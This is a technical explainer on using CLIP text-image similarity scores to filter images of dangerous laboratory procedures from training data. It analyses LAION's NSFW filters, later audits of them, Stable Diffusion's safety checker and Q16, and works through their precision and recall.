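# Using CLIP text-image similarity to filter technical and laboratory images from training data

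## How CLIP compares an image with a sentence, and the filtering task

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, takes a picture and a piece of text and returns a number for how well the two match. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them on the web. They found that it could sort photographs into categories given only a written name for each category, without any labelled examples. Builders of training datasets soon began using the scores to find unwanted images. Scoring takes little compute, so they can compare billions of images with a description of something unwanted, usually sexual or violent material, and tag or drop those that score high.

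The same method might find pictures that show how to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. The task is to remove those pictures from a large image collection and keep ordinary technical photographs, such as a stock picture of a scientist holding a flask, a catalogue shot of a centrifuge, or a school chemistry lesson. Keeping the ordinary ones is probably harder, since both groups are full of gloves, glassware and benches. A harmless technique, such as streaking an agar plate, can stand in for the dangerous one. Streaking means dragging a loop of bacteria across a dish of nutrient jelly so that separate colonies grow. The filter should remove a picture of a hand streaking a plate and keep a picture of plates stacked in a fridge.

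The motive for filtering images comes from work on text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology (knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons) from the training data of language models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training meant to restore that knowledge. The study filtered only text, so a model that also trains on images might learn from a photograph or diagram what the text filter removed.

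### Training on matched pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. Radford and colleagues tried two designs for the image encoder. Most filters use the Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Names such as ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the size of the network (base or large) and the width of a patch in pixels. The text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it can take a sentence or a short paragraph but not a full written protocol.

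The last step of each encoder maps its output into a common space, producing a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries. CLIP then normalises each embedding by dividing it by its length as a vector, which puts all of them on a sphere of radius 1. The cosine of the angle between an image embedding *x* and a text embedding *y* is then their dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A cosine of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

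Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to write the caption of each picture word by word. This was slow, since many different captions would suit the same picture. They switched to an easier exercise, in which the model only has to pick out which caption belongs to which picture. Each training step takes a batch of *N* = 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption. Of the *N* × *N* results, *N* belong to real pairs and the rest to mismatches. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for the image side

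$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption among all 32,768 in the batch. A second term is computed the same way from the probability of the true image for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two terms. The loss falls when true pairs move closer together and when mismatched pairs move apart.

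τ is the temperature. Dividing the cosines by τ widens the differences between them before the exponential turns them into probabilities. Training starts τ at 0.07 and adjusts it along with the model's other parameters. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling at a factor of 100 because training became unstable beyond it. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the finished model's temperature as 1/100, which is exactly at that cap. At this temperature, a cosine lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.05 multiplies them by almost 150.

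CLIP's only supervision is which text appeared with which picture. If a photograph of plate streaking is captioned "Our new teaching lab", that pair does not help CLIP recognise streaking. Radford and colleagues tried to cover a wide range of subjects by using 500,000 words and phrases as search terms and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each, but a caption that contains a search term may not describe what the hands in the picture are doing.

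### From a description to a score

CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning without labelled images. The designer writes a text prompt for each class, embeds it once and stores the result. Each new image then needs one pass through the image encoder and one dot product per prompt. If the image embeddings are also stored, the designer can rewrite the prompts and search the whole collection again without re-encoding the images. This is the main practical reason to use CLIP rather than a vision-language model that answers questions about images one at a time.

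The wording of the sentence affects how accurately CLIP classifies an image. A bare class name is often ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses "crane" for both the machine and the bird. Captions are also rarely a single word, so a bare name resembles little in the training data. Radford and colleagues found that putting the name in a template, "A photo of a {label}.", raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Adding the general category helped with narrow classes, as in "a type of pet" after the name of a breed. They gained another 3.5 points by writing 80 templates, embedding the class name in each, and averaging the 80 embeddings into one. Because they averaged the embeddings and not the resulting probabilities, the averaged prompt takes no more computation per image than a single one. A filter can therefore gain a few points of accuracy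 without slowing down, and its results depend less on one phrase.

### Two decision rules

A cosine is not yet a decision. One rule is an absolute threshold: choose a cutoff *t* and flag every image whose cosine with the target prompt reaches it. The other is a softmax over several prompts, which is how Radford and colleagues classified images. It multiplies each cosine *c* by the scale *s* = 100 and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

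$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s\,c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,c_j)}$$

The two rules can disagree about the same image. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a hand streaking an agar plate", 0.25 with "a photo of a person cooking" and 0.24 with "a photo of a workshop". Scaling by 100 gives 27, 25 and 24. The shares depend only on the differences between these numbers, so the first prompt's share is 1 / (1 + e⁻² + e⁻³) = 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.050), or about 84%. A contrast prompt describes something the target might be confused with, such as "a photo of agar plates on a laboratory bench". If that prompt is added and has a cosine of 0.28, the first prompt's share falls to 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.050 + e¹) = 1 / 3.90, or about 26%. The image's cosine with the first prompt is still 0.27, so a threshold of 0.26 flags it both times, while a rule that requires a share above 50% flags it only before the contrast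 prompt is added.

The 84% is therefore the first prompt's score relative to two other texts that were clearly worse matches, not the probability that the picture shows streaking. One text always ranks highest, even if none of them fits, so a photograph of a dog scored only against laboratory prompts is still labeled as some laboratory technique. Applying a threshold to the similarity score avoids this, but it doesn't discount what all laboratory pictures have in common. A generic bench scene may pass the threshold for streaking merely because it looks like a laboratory.

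Contrast prompts are meant to fix that, but the softmax splits the probability among the texts even when more than one fits the image. A picture of somebody streaking a plate, for example, is usually also a picture of agar plates on a bench. If the broader text scores higher, the filter lets a true target through.

*CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) shows how much CLIP's accuracy can depend on the list of texts. One of its test sets has vague classes such as "large man-made outdoor things", which covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. Scoring images against the class names gave 59.6% accuracy. Novack and colleagues then scored the same images against the names of the specific things inside each class, combined those scores with the broad ones, and counted an image matched to "bridge" as belonging to the class that contains bridges. Accuracy rose to 85.3% with the same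 CLIP model and no further training. Using subclasses guessed by the language model GPT-3 raised it only to 65.0%. A filter designer would therefore probably do better to name the specific things visible in a procedure instead of its general heading, and would need someone who knows the procedure to list them.

### Why 0.3 counts as high

Even a good match scores well below 1. In *DATACOMP*, a project on choosing training data for CLIP-like models, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) scored web images against their own captions with two sizes of CLIP and recorded what share of the pairs each cutoff keeps.

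| Share of pairs kept | Cutoff, ViT-B/32 | Cutoff, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.384 | 0.364 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

With the smaller model, 80% of pairs score between 0.193 and 0.325. A score of 0.3 puts a pair in the top fifth with that model and the top tenth with the larger one. Cutoffs used in practice fall within this range. *ReSpec* (2025) compares its own method of selecting video clips with plain CLIP filters applied to the clips' frames, using cutoffs from 0.2 to 0.3. The dataset builder LAION chose its cutoffs from the same range.

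The scores fall in a low range because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 photographs and their captions and compared the embeddings within each group. Two images had an average cosine of 0.47 and two captions 0.51, though most were unrelated. Images therefore lie in one narrow cone of the space, and texts in another. The centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, a separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. The squared length of a group's centre is about the average cosine within the group, and the average cosine between the groups is the dot product of the two centres. An unrelated image and caption should therefore score roughly (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2, or about 0.15. In practice the scale starts near 0.15, and a well-matched pair reaches perhaps twice that.

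Training does little to push the cosines of real pairs higher, because the loss depends only on differences between cosines. Adding 0.5 to every cosine in the batch would leave the loss unchanged. At a scale of 100, a true caption whose cosine is 0.15 above each of the 32,767 others already receives about 99% of the probability, so a larger lead would barely lower the loss.

The cause of the gap is still disputed. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random starting weights, which place the two encoders' outputs in different cones, and to a loss that then keeps them apart. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that the gap emerges even when training starts without one, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews these explanations and concludes that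 a mechanistic account is still missing. For filter design, the cause matters less than the gap's size, which changes with the size of the encoders, as *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found. A cutoff tuned on one model therefore has a different effect on another. In the table, a cutoff of 0.28 keeps about 30% of pairs with one CLIP model and less than 20% with the other.

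### Prompt scores, caption scores and probes

The figures in the table are caption scores, which compare each image with the text it was found with. A filter for laboratory procedures needs prompt scores, which compare every image with the same fixed text. Both are calculated the same way, but a caption score measures whether the text describes the picture, not whether the picture shows a laboratory procedure. Filtering on caption scores removes mismatched pairs but keeps a clear photograph of plate streaking with an accurate caption, which is the most instructive kind of pair. The table is also only a loose guide to prompt scores. A fixed sentence about agar plates has no connection with most images on the web, so its scores should generally be lower than those of the images' own captions.

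Designers who have labelled images can train a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the embeddings from the frozen image encoder. The probe multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Radford and colleagues point out that a zero-shot prompt is also a linear classifier, which uses the text embedding as its weights instead of learning them from labelled images. Both classifiers draw a flat boundary through the embedding space.

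In their tests, a written prompt performed on average about as well as a probe trained on four labelled images per class. Results varied widely between datasets. On some, a single labelled image per class did better than the prompt, while on one it took an estimated 184 per class to match it. On most datasets, prompts scored 10 to 25 percentage points below probes trained on all the training data, and they were notably weak on specialised material such as tumour slides and aircraft variants. This suggests that the embedding often contains a distinction that the prompt fails to pick out. If a probe also fails, rewording the prompt is unlikely to help.

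Gadre and colleagues trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings of labelled images to detect sexual content. Doing the same for a dangerous procedure would require experts to collect and label pictures of it, which would create a sensitive dataset. Prompts are attractive because they don't require such a dataset.

### The models that followed CLIP

Several newer models also compare images with text but are trained differently. Like the first SigLIP, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) learns to classify each image-text combination in a batch separately as a match or mismatch, rather than comparing captions against each other. It adds a decoder that learns to write captions and locate the things described. Late in training, the image encoder also learns to predict the features of hidden patches, and those of the whole picture from a part of it. A tenth of the pairs come from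 web pages in languages other than English. One variant keeps the picture's original proportions instead of making it square, which Google DeepMind's team expects to help with documents. Because the loss is calculated for each pair separately, an absolute threshold suits SigLIP scores better than CLIP scores. The gap between image and text embeddings remains, according to *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026).

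Meta's two successors stay closer to the original. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) mainly change the data and leave CLIP's architecture almost intact. They match captions from across the world against lists of concepts in more than 300 languages, reduce the share of common concepts so that rare ones remain represented, and train a larger model on more pairs. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) keep the contrastive loss as the main training objective but raise image resolution in stages, use bigger batches, and crop and recolour the images more heavily. They then fine-tune on 22 million videos with machine-written captions. They also found that the most useful features for several tasks are in the network's middle layers. A text prompt is compared only with the final embedding, so a probe on an earlier layer may have access to more useful features.

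Two models from 2026 aim to capture detail within the image. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the contrastive loss with a second loss on every image patch, visible or masked, and trains on web captions mixed with synthetic ones at several levels of detail. *FineViT* (2026) trains first on masked images without any text, then applies the SigLIP loss at the images' native resolution throughout. SigLIP 2 is still the usual choice. Its variants took the top places in an October comparison, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), and *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), from November, builds on it to handle video and sound.

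### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe how well any of these models filters. Recall is the share of target images that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are targets, and prevalence is the share of targets in the whole collection. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*,

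$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The filter's precision is low mainly because targets are rare. In a collection of a billion images that includes 10,000 targets, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 9,000 targets and about 10 million harmless images, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged images is a target. On a test set made up half of targets and half of harmless images, the same filter would have a precision of 99%. To reach 50% precision on the billion-image collection at the same recall, it could wrongly flag no more than nine in every million harmless images.

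A filter can be usable despite poor precision. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. For the last stage of training, they also tried a less strict filter, in which a trained classifier reviewed the documents flagged by the keywords and returned some of them to the training data. A CLIP prompt could serve the same purpose as the keyword list, with a slower model checking the images it flags.

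However, an image filter's false positives would fall mostly on pictures that resemble the target. If the billion images include 5 million harmless laboratory photographs, a filter could discard all of them and nothing else, and still have a false-positive rate of only 0.5%. The relevant rate for this task is the one among ordinary technical photographs, and measuring it requires a test set with many of them.

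## LAION: from keyword matching to trained detectors

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released two of the largest public collections of captioned web images and screened both for sexual content. It used keywords alone for LAION-400M, released in August 2021, and classifiers trained on example images for LAION-5B, released in March 2022. Together, the two releases come close to a full-scale trial of prompt filtering, although LAION published no test of both methods on the same images.

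### The rule in LAION-400M

LAION-400M holds 413 million pairs of images and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how LAION filtered them. LAION embedded every image and caption with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and dropped pairs whose embeddings had a similarity below 0.3. It then compared the same image embeddings with a list of category words. The list included harmless words, such as "selfie", "illustration" and "landscape", and words that pointed to NSFW ("not safe for work", or explicit) material, such as "porn" and "sex".

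The tag depended only on the two words with the highest cosine similarity to the image. LAION tagged the image NSFW if both were NSFW words, UNSURE if one was, and UNLIKELY if neither was. The filter was zero-shot because LAION used no labelled images to set it up.

The rule has no cutoff on the cosine, so its results depend heavily on the choice of harmless words. Suppose a designer copied it for plate streaking, with "streaking bacteria" as a flagged word and "agar plate" and "laboratory" among the harmless ones. A picture of a hand streaking a plate might have cosines of 0.28 with "agar plate", 0.26 with "laboratory" and 0.25 with "streaking bacteria". The rule would tag it UNLIKELY, even though all three descriptions are true. Deleting "laboratory" from the list would change the tag to UNSURE. LAION's list probably had this weakness too, since an explicit selfie also matches the harmless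 word "selfie". The rule can also wrongly flag a picture that resembles nothing on the list, if an NSFW word happens to be among its two best matches.

LAION checked the images tagged NSFW or UNSURE further for potentially illegal material. It deleted those with words about children in the caption, then those whose embeddings were close to the embeddings of words for minors or animals. It did not run these checks on images tagged UNLIKELY, so the checks could not catch explicit images that the first rule had missed.

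### LAION's hand check

LAION labelled 3,456 samples of the dataset by hand and compared the labels with the tags. Schuhmann gives the counts:

| | Tagged as explicit | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images | 4 | 8 |
| Harmless images | 73 | 3,371 |

Precision is 4 / (4 + 73), or about 5%, so roughly 19 of every 20 tagged pictures were harmless. Recall is 4 / (4 + 8), or about 33%. The false-positive rate is 73 / (73 + 3,371), or about 2.1%. The tag was right for 97.7% of the pictures. A filter that never tagged anything would have been right for 99.7%, because only 12 pictures were explicit.

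Twelve pictures are too few to measure recall well. With 4 of the 12 caught, the exact 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 10% to 65%. The false-positive rate is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 1.7% to 2.7%, because it was measured on 3,444 harmless pictures.

The check probably counted UNSURE as a positive result. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), the dataset's paper, reports that less than 1% of images were detected as NSFW, but 77 of the 3,456 samples, or 2.2%, came out positive. Unless the sample was unusual, the extra positives must be UNSURE images. In that case, a user who removed only the images tagged NSFW would have caught at most four of the twelve explicit pictures.

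The check may also understate recall, because the sample came from the dataset after LAION had deleted some of the flagged images. The filter had correctly flagged any explicit images among those deleted, but they could not appear in the sample.

Schuhmann calls the tag conservative and writes that it reduced false negatives but increased false positives. The counts support the claim about false positives, but the claim about false negatives is true only by comparison with a stricter rule, such as flagging an image only when both of its best matches are NSFW words. The filter missed twice as many explicit pictures as it caught.

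LAION's filtering may have seemed cautious because its team inspected samples that the filtering steps had removed and found many harmless ones. This kind of inspection reveals false positives but not false negatives, because the images the filter missed are still in the uninspected part of the dataset. Anyone who tuned a laboratory-image filter by browsing only the flagged images would also risk overlooking the ones it missed.

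Schuhmann also argued that the tagging errors were not a problem because less than 1% of the dataset was explicit. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit how often people come across explicit images. The argument is weaker for images that show instructions, because a handful of clear ones might teach a model most of what the filter's designer wanted to keep out.

### An outside audit

Soon after the release, people using LAION's search page noticed that ordinary queries returned explicit pictures. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, confirmed this with their own searches and then tested the tags. They downloaded the captions, web addresses and tags of the whole dataset and selected pairs whose caption contained a given word, such as "Desi", a term for people and things of South Asian origin. They then searched the captions and addresses of these pairs for any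 of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Word in the caption | Pairs with a listed term | Tagged NSFW | Tagged UNSURE | Tagged UNLIKELY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 11,782 | 1.4% | 19.4% | 79.2% |
| Nun | 2,761 | 9.9% | 31.3% | 58.8% |
| Latina | 10,658 | 8.6% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

Birhane and colleagues matched text without checking the images behind it, so the last column is not a miss rate. They describe a simple string match, and if it also matched parts of words, "hot" would have picked up every "photo" and "hotel" in a web address. They also found indecent captions on harmless pictures, and acknowledged that the task needs more sophisticated methods.

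Still, the audit adds to LAION's check because it covers about 25,000 pairs, while LAION's check had 12 explicit pictures. The explicit search results also show that many such images remained in the dataset. The share tagged NSFW or UNSURE ranges from 21% for "Desi" to 62% for "Latina". Some of this variation may come from false matches in the text, but the filter's recall may also have depended heavily on the kind of picture.

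### The same rates on a billion images

The hand check took place where about one picture in 290 was explicit. Pictures of a particular laboratory procedure would be far rarer. As an illustration, take a collection of a billion images with a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, which means 10,000 targets, and apply the rates from LAION's check:

- Targets found: 10,000 × 0.333, or about 3,300
- Targets missed: about 6,700
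- Harmless images flagged: 999,990,000 × 0.0212, or about 21 million

A slower model checking the flagged images would have 21 million to review, of which only about one in 6,400 would be a target. For half the images it confirmed to be targets, it could wrongly confirm only about one harmless image in 6,400. It also couldn't recover the 6,700 targets that weren't flagged.

If the designer discards everything flagged, the false positives matter less. The filter would remove about 2.1% of the collection, a much smaller share than O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list did. The misses are more serious because two thirds of the targets stay in the training data.

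The projection assumes that the two rates would hold for a different subject, a different list of words and a much rarer target, and that the harmless images are a similar mixture to those in LAION-400M. The recall figure is the weakest part, since its confidence interval alone gives a range of about 1,000 to 6,500 targets found. For laboratory procedures, the true figure might well be at the low end. CLIP has probably seen many clear examples of sexual images, because they are common on the web and their captions often name what they show. But LAION used bare keywords, and a carefully written set of full-sentence prompts might do better.

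### Keywords as a way of finding training images

LAION-5B has 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 14 times as many as its predecessor, LAION-400M. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) still used similarity to keywords, but to collect training examples for a classifier. They chose keywords for five categories: "neutral", "drawing", "porn", "hentai" (explicit drawings in a Japanese style) and "sexy". They searched LAION-400M for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the keywords, and added artwork from the Wikiart and Danbooru collections.

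The resulting training set had about 682,000 images. About 370,000 were neutral, 208,000 were in the "porn" category, and 105,000 were in the other three categories combined. Explicit images made up 40% of this set, compared with 0.35% of the earlier hand-checked samples.

Keyword similarity is better suited to finding training examples for a classifier than to tagging images, because only the top of the ranking needs to be mostly correct. The search can miss thousands of explicit pictures that match the keyword poorly, and the classifier may still learn to recognise them. But if a keyword such as "porn" retrieves one style of photograph and misses another, a classifier trained on the results could overlook the second style too.

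Schuhmann and colleagues first trained an EfficientNet, a network that works directly on the pixels and doesn't use CLIP once the training images are collected. They tested it on 1,000 images from each category, with labels checked by hand. It flagged 96.45% of the 3,000 explicit images, missing about 106, and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the 2,000 harmless ones, or about 159.

These two figures apply only to the EfficientNet. LAION then switched to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that takes a stored CLIP embedding as input. It is a linear probe with a few extra layers. The training set may also have changed. The paper reports 682,000 images for the EfficientNet, while a later outside audit put the MLP's training set at about 242,000.

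In the dataset announcement, *LAION-5B*, Beaumont (2022) reports that the MLP was 96.1% accurate on a balanced test set of 3,000 hand-labelled images. If "balanced" means half safe and half unsafe, the roughly 117 errors imply a recall of at least about 92% (if every error was a missed unsafe image) and a false-positive rate of at most about 8% (if every error was a false alarm).

The MLP using ViT-B/32 embeddings scored 96.0%, almost the same as the one using the larger ViT-L/14. This result is especially useful for judging prompts because the LAION-400M rule also used ViT-B/32. Comparing those embeddings with category words identified about a third of the explicit images, while the small trained network identified at least nine in ten. The test sets were different, and the balanced one may have contained more obvious cases, so the true difference could be smaller. However, the choice of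 test images alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most likely, the embeddings already separated explicit from harmless images, and the category words were a poor guide to the boundary between them.

Training did not solve the problem of rare targets, though. With a cutoff of 0.5, the MLP tagged 2.9% of LAION-5B's English pairs as unsafe, so its false-positive rate on web images can't have been much above 3%. If it was close to that, the MLP would flag about 9,200 of the 10,000 targets in the same billion-image collection, along with nearly 30 million harmless images. It improves on keywords almost entirely by finding more of the targets.

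### The cost of embedding

The MLP probably also needed less computation, because it could reuse the embeddings LAION was already computing for its search page, whereas an EfficientNet has to process every image again. Schuhmann and colleagues needed 32 A100s, then a leading data-centre GPU, for a week to embed LAION-5B with ViT-L/14. Each GPU processed 312 images per second with that model and 1,800 with ViT-B/32, which would have cut the time to little more than a day.

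The week comes to about 5,400 GPU-hours, or roughly 900 per billion images. At an assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour, embedding a billion images would cost about $1,800, excluding downloads. The embeddings for LAION-5B take up 9 terabytes. Once they have been computed, filtering with a prompt saves almost no compute compared with running a small classifier trained on them, since both need only one pass through the stored embeddings.

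### How the trained detector treats ordinary photographs

LAION's own tests don't show how the MLP handles harmless images that resemble its target. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran the MLP on three sets of harmless images and counted any score above 0.7 as a flag. They ran the same images through the safety checker supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which defines its targets only with text. The checker compares each image with 17 undisclosed concepts and flags it if its similarity to any of them passes a cutoff.

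| Harmless test images | Flagged by LAION's detector | Flagged by the text-based filter |
|---|---|---|
| 11,685 pictures without people | 0.009% | 1.1% |
| 11,628 pictures of people from MSCOCO | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| 11,106 pictures of people from Google Conceptual Captions | 7.5% | 4.7% |

LAION's detector flagged only one of the pictures without people. On the Conceptual Captions set, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. Many of the women in the flagged pictures were playing sports, eating or posing for the camera. Leu and colleagues masked parts of the images to see which regions affected the score and found that the detector relied mainly on faces, especially women's. The text-based filter had a smaller gap, flagging 5.5% of the pictures of women and 4.1% of those of men, but it also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

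The mistakes seem to have different causes. The text-based filter wrongly matched its concepts to objects of a similar shape. The trained detector had apparently learned to associate women's faces with explicit content, and the two may well have often appeared together in its training images. Its false-positive rate for women in the Conceptual Captions set was about 2,000 times its rate for pictures without people. A detector trained on pictures of plate streaking could easily learn to rely on gloves and Petri dishes in the same way. Its false-positive rate would then be close to zero on holiday photos and very high on ordinary laboratory photographs.

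Leu and colleagues did not measure recall, so the comparison doesn't show which filter is better overall. They had no reliable set of explicit images and were wary of downloading and possessing one. People testing a filter for dangerous procedures would have a similar difficulty.

### Does the watermark detector use CLIP?

LAION-5B also has a score for watermarks, the faint logos that stock-photo sites print across their pictures. A watermark is a small detail laid over an unrelated scene. If the watermark detector uses CLIP embeddings and works well, that would suggest the embeddings keep fine details of the kind that distinguish one laboratory technique from another.

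LAION's documents disagree on whether the watermark tags were computed from CLIP embeddings. In an appendix, Schuhmann and colleagues list "NSFW and watermark" as tags computed from CLIP embeddings, and they name a single tool that reads stored embeddings for the inference. Beaumont says the same about the tags in his list of steps, but further down he lists the embedding tool for the NSFW score only and names a separate program for watermarks. He also calls the NSFW detector "clip based" but does not describe the watermark detector that way.

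LAION (2022) published the separate program in its own repository with a stand-alone model file. Most likely, the watermark detector works on pixels and the appendix conflates the two tags. The watermark scores should therefore not count as evidence of what CLIP embeddings contain.

LAION trained this detector on 90,000 images, half of them watermarked. It found most of the watermarked images by searching LAION-400M with prompts such as "cat watermark" and "landscape watermark". In the other half, it deliberately included slides and memes, which a poor detector would confuse with watermarked images because they contain writing. A laboratory filter could use the same approach, with stacked agar plates and empty benches as the negative examples.

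LAION never produced a satisfactory test set for watermarks, because people disagreed about what counted as a watermark. Some included small transparent text at the bottom of a picture, and others didn't. In *Watermark detection model*, a GitHub discussion (robvanvolt, 2022), the team behind the COYO image dataset was asked about its own detector and replied that it had tried LAION's and found it unsuitable, partly because the criteria are so vague. The criterion "shows how to carry out a procedure" is at least as hard to define. A picture of the equipment laid out in order might count for one expert and not for another, so the filter's measured recall would depend on whose view the test set followed.

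### Later use of the detector

In 2023 a researcher at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and LAION withdrew the dataset. For the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links. It found them by comparing hashes (digital fingerprints of files) with child-protection organisations' lists of known illegal images, and concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough for this purpose. Hash matching finds only files that somebody has already identified, so using it here would require a similar list of hazardous laboratory images.

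The trained detector is still used for ordinary sexual content. LAION set cutoffs on its scores for both versions of Re-LAION-5B, and NVIDIA includes it in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data. According to the toolkit's *NSFW Filter* documentation page, the program downloads the MLP from LAION's repository and by default removes images that score above 0.5. Users can change this cutoff, though NVIDIA advises them to look at a sample of scores first. The documentation for release 26.04, from 2026, describes the same filter, four years after LAION published the detector.

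### The precedent for prompt-only filtering

LAION's change of method is evidence against using prompts alone to decide what to remove. Sexual content should be one of the easier targets because it is common, visually distinctive and plainly named in captions, yet keywords still seem to have missed most of it. LAION kept using keywords to find examples but used trained classifiers for the final score. It did the same for a wider range of offensive images with Q16, a classifier that also works on CLIP embeddings.

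The evidence against prompts is limited. LAION tested one list of bare words with one decision rule on an early CLIP model, and the recall figure comes from twelve pictures. The results don't rule out that a filter with full sentences, well-chosen contrast prompts and a cutoff tuned to the collection could work.

LAION's second method would be difficult to copy for a rare procedure. If 1 in 100,000 images showed the procedure, LAION-400M would contain only about 4,000 pictures of it, compared with the 208,000 images in LAION's "porn" category. A keyword search would retrieve some of these pictures mixed with ordinary laboratory scenes, and an expert would have to separate them. A linear probe can work with far fewer examples than LAION used, so a few hundred might be enough.

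A team that filters with prompts still has to collect some sensitive images, because it needs labelled examples to measure how many the filter misses. If the true recall is around 90%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 of these images. The team could use some of them to train a probe, then compare both methods on the rest.

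## Filters with fixed and learned prompts, measured on 10,000 images

LAION's keyword rule had no cutoffs, and nobody had tuned it on labelled images. The 2022 filter supplied with the image generator Stable Diffusion also uses written concepts but gives each its own cutoff. Q16, also from 2022, starts from written prompts and adjusts them using labelled images. A 2024 benchmark of about 10,000 images tested the Stable Diffusion filter and Q16.

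### Fixed concepts with separate cutoffs

Stable Diffusion's filter, the text-based filter that Leu and colleagues tested, checks each picture after the model has generated it and before the user sees it. Leu and colleagues and Boykis (2022) count 17 concepts, while other accounts give 20. The code of Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a version of the same filter for another programming language, has 17 concepts plus a separate group of three, which explains the difference. Each concept has a cutoff that the developers set by hand. According to natolambert in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed addition to the model's documentation, the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

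The filter flags a picture when its cosine similarity *c*ₖ with any concept *k* exceeds that concept's cutoff *t*ₖ. Separate cutoffs are useful because some texts score higher than others on almost everything. "A photo of a laboratory" might reach 0.25 on any bench scene, while "a photo of a hand streaking an agar plate" might reach it only on a close match. A single cutoff would be too low for the first text or too high for the second.

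The drawback is that false positives add up across concepts. If each of 20 concepts wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of harmless pictures, the filter would flag 2% of them. The filter also has no contrast prompts to lower the score of a lookalike. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski (2023) decided against using the filter to measure unsafe output because it had too many false positives, but still thought it suitable for warning users.

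### What tuning changes in Q16

Q16 is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might be offensive, threatening or otherwise upsetting. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) began with two prompts of the form "This image is about something positive" and "... negative", and converted them to embeddings with CLIP's text encoder. They then adjusted the two embeddings directly, without changing the prompts' wording or either of CLIP's encoders.

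Call the normalised embeddings *z*₋ (negative) and *z*₊ (positive). With two prompts, the softmax described earlier simplifies to

$$p(\text{negative} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-s\, x \cdot (z_- - z_+)\right)}$$

The classification depends only on the difference *w* = *z*₋ − *z*₊. An image counts as negative when its dot product with *w* is above zero, so the boundary is flat, as with a linear probe. With written prompts, *w* has to be the difference between two text-encoder embeddings of real sentences. Tuning removes this restriction. For each labelled image, with *y* = 1 if people rated it negative and 0 otherwise, training shifts *z*₋ by an amount proportional to (*y* − *p*)*x* and *z*₊ by the opposite amount. A negative image that the classifier missed therefore moves *z*₋ towards its embedding, while an image it already gets right has almost no effect.

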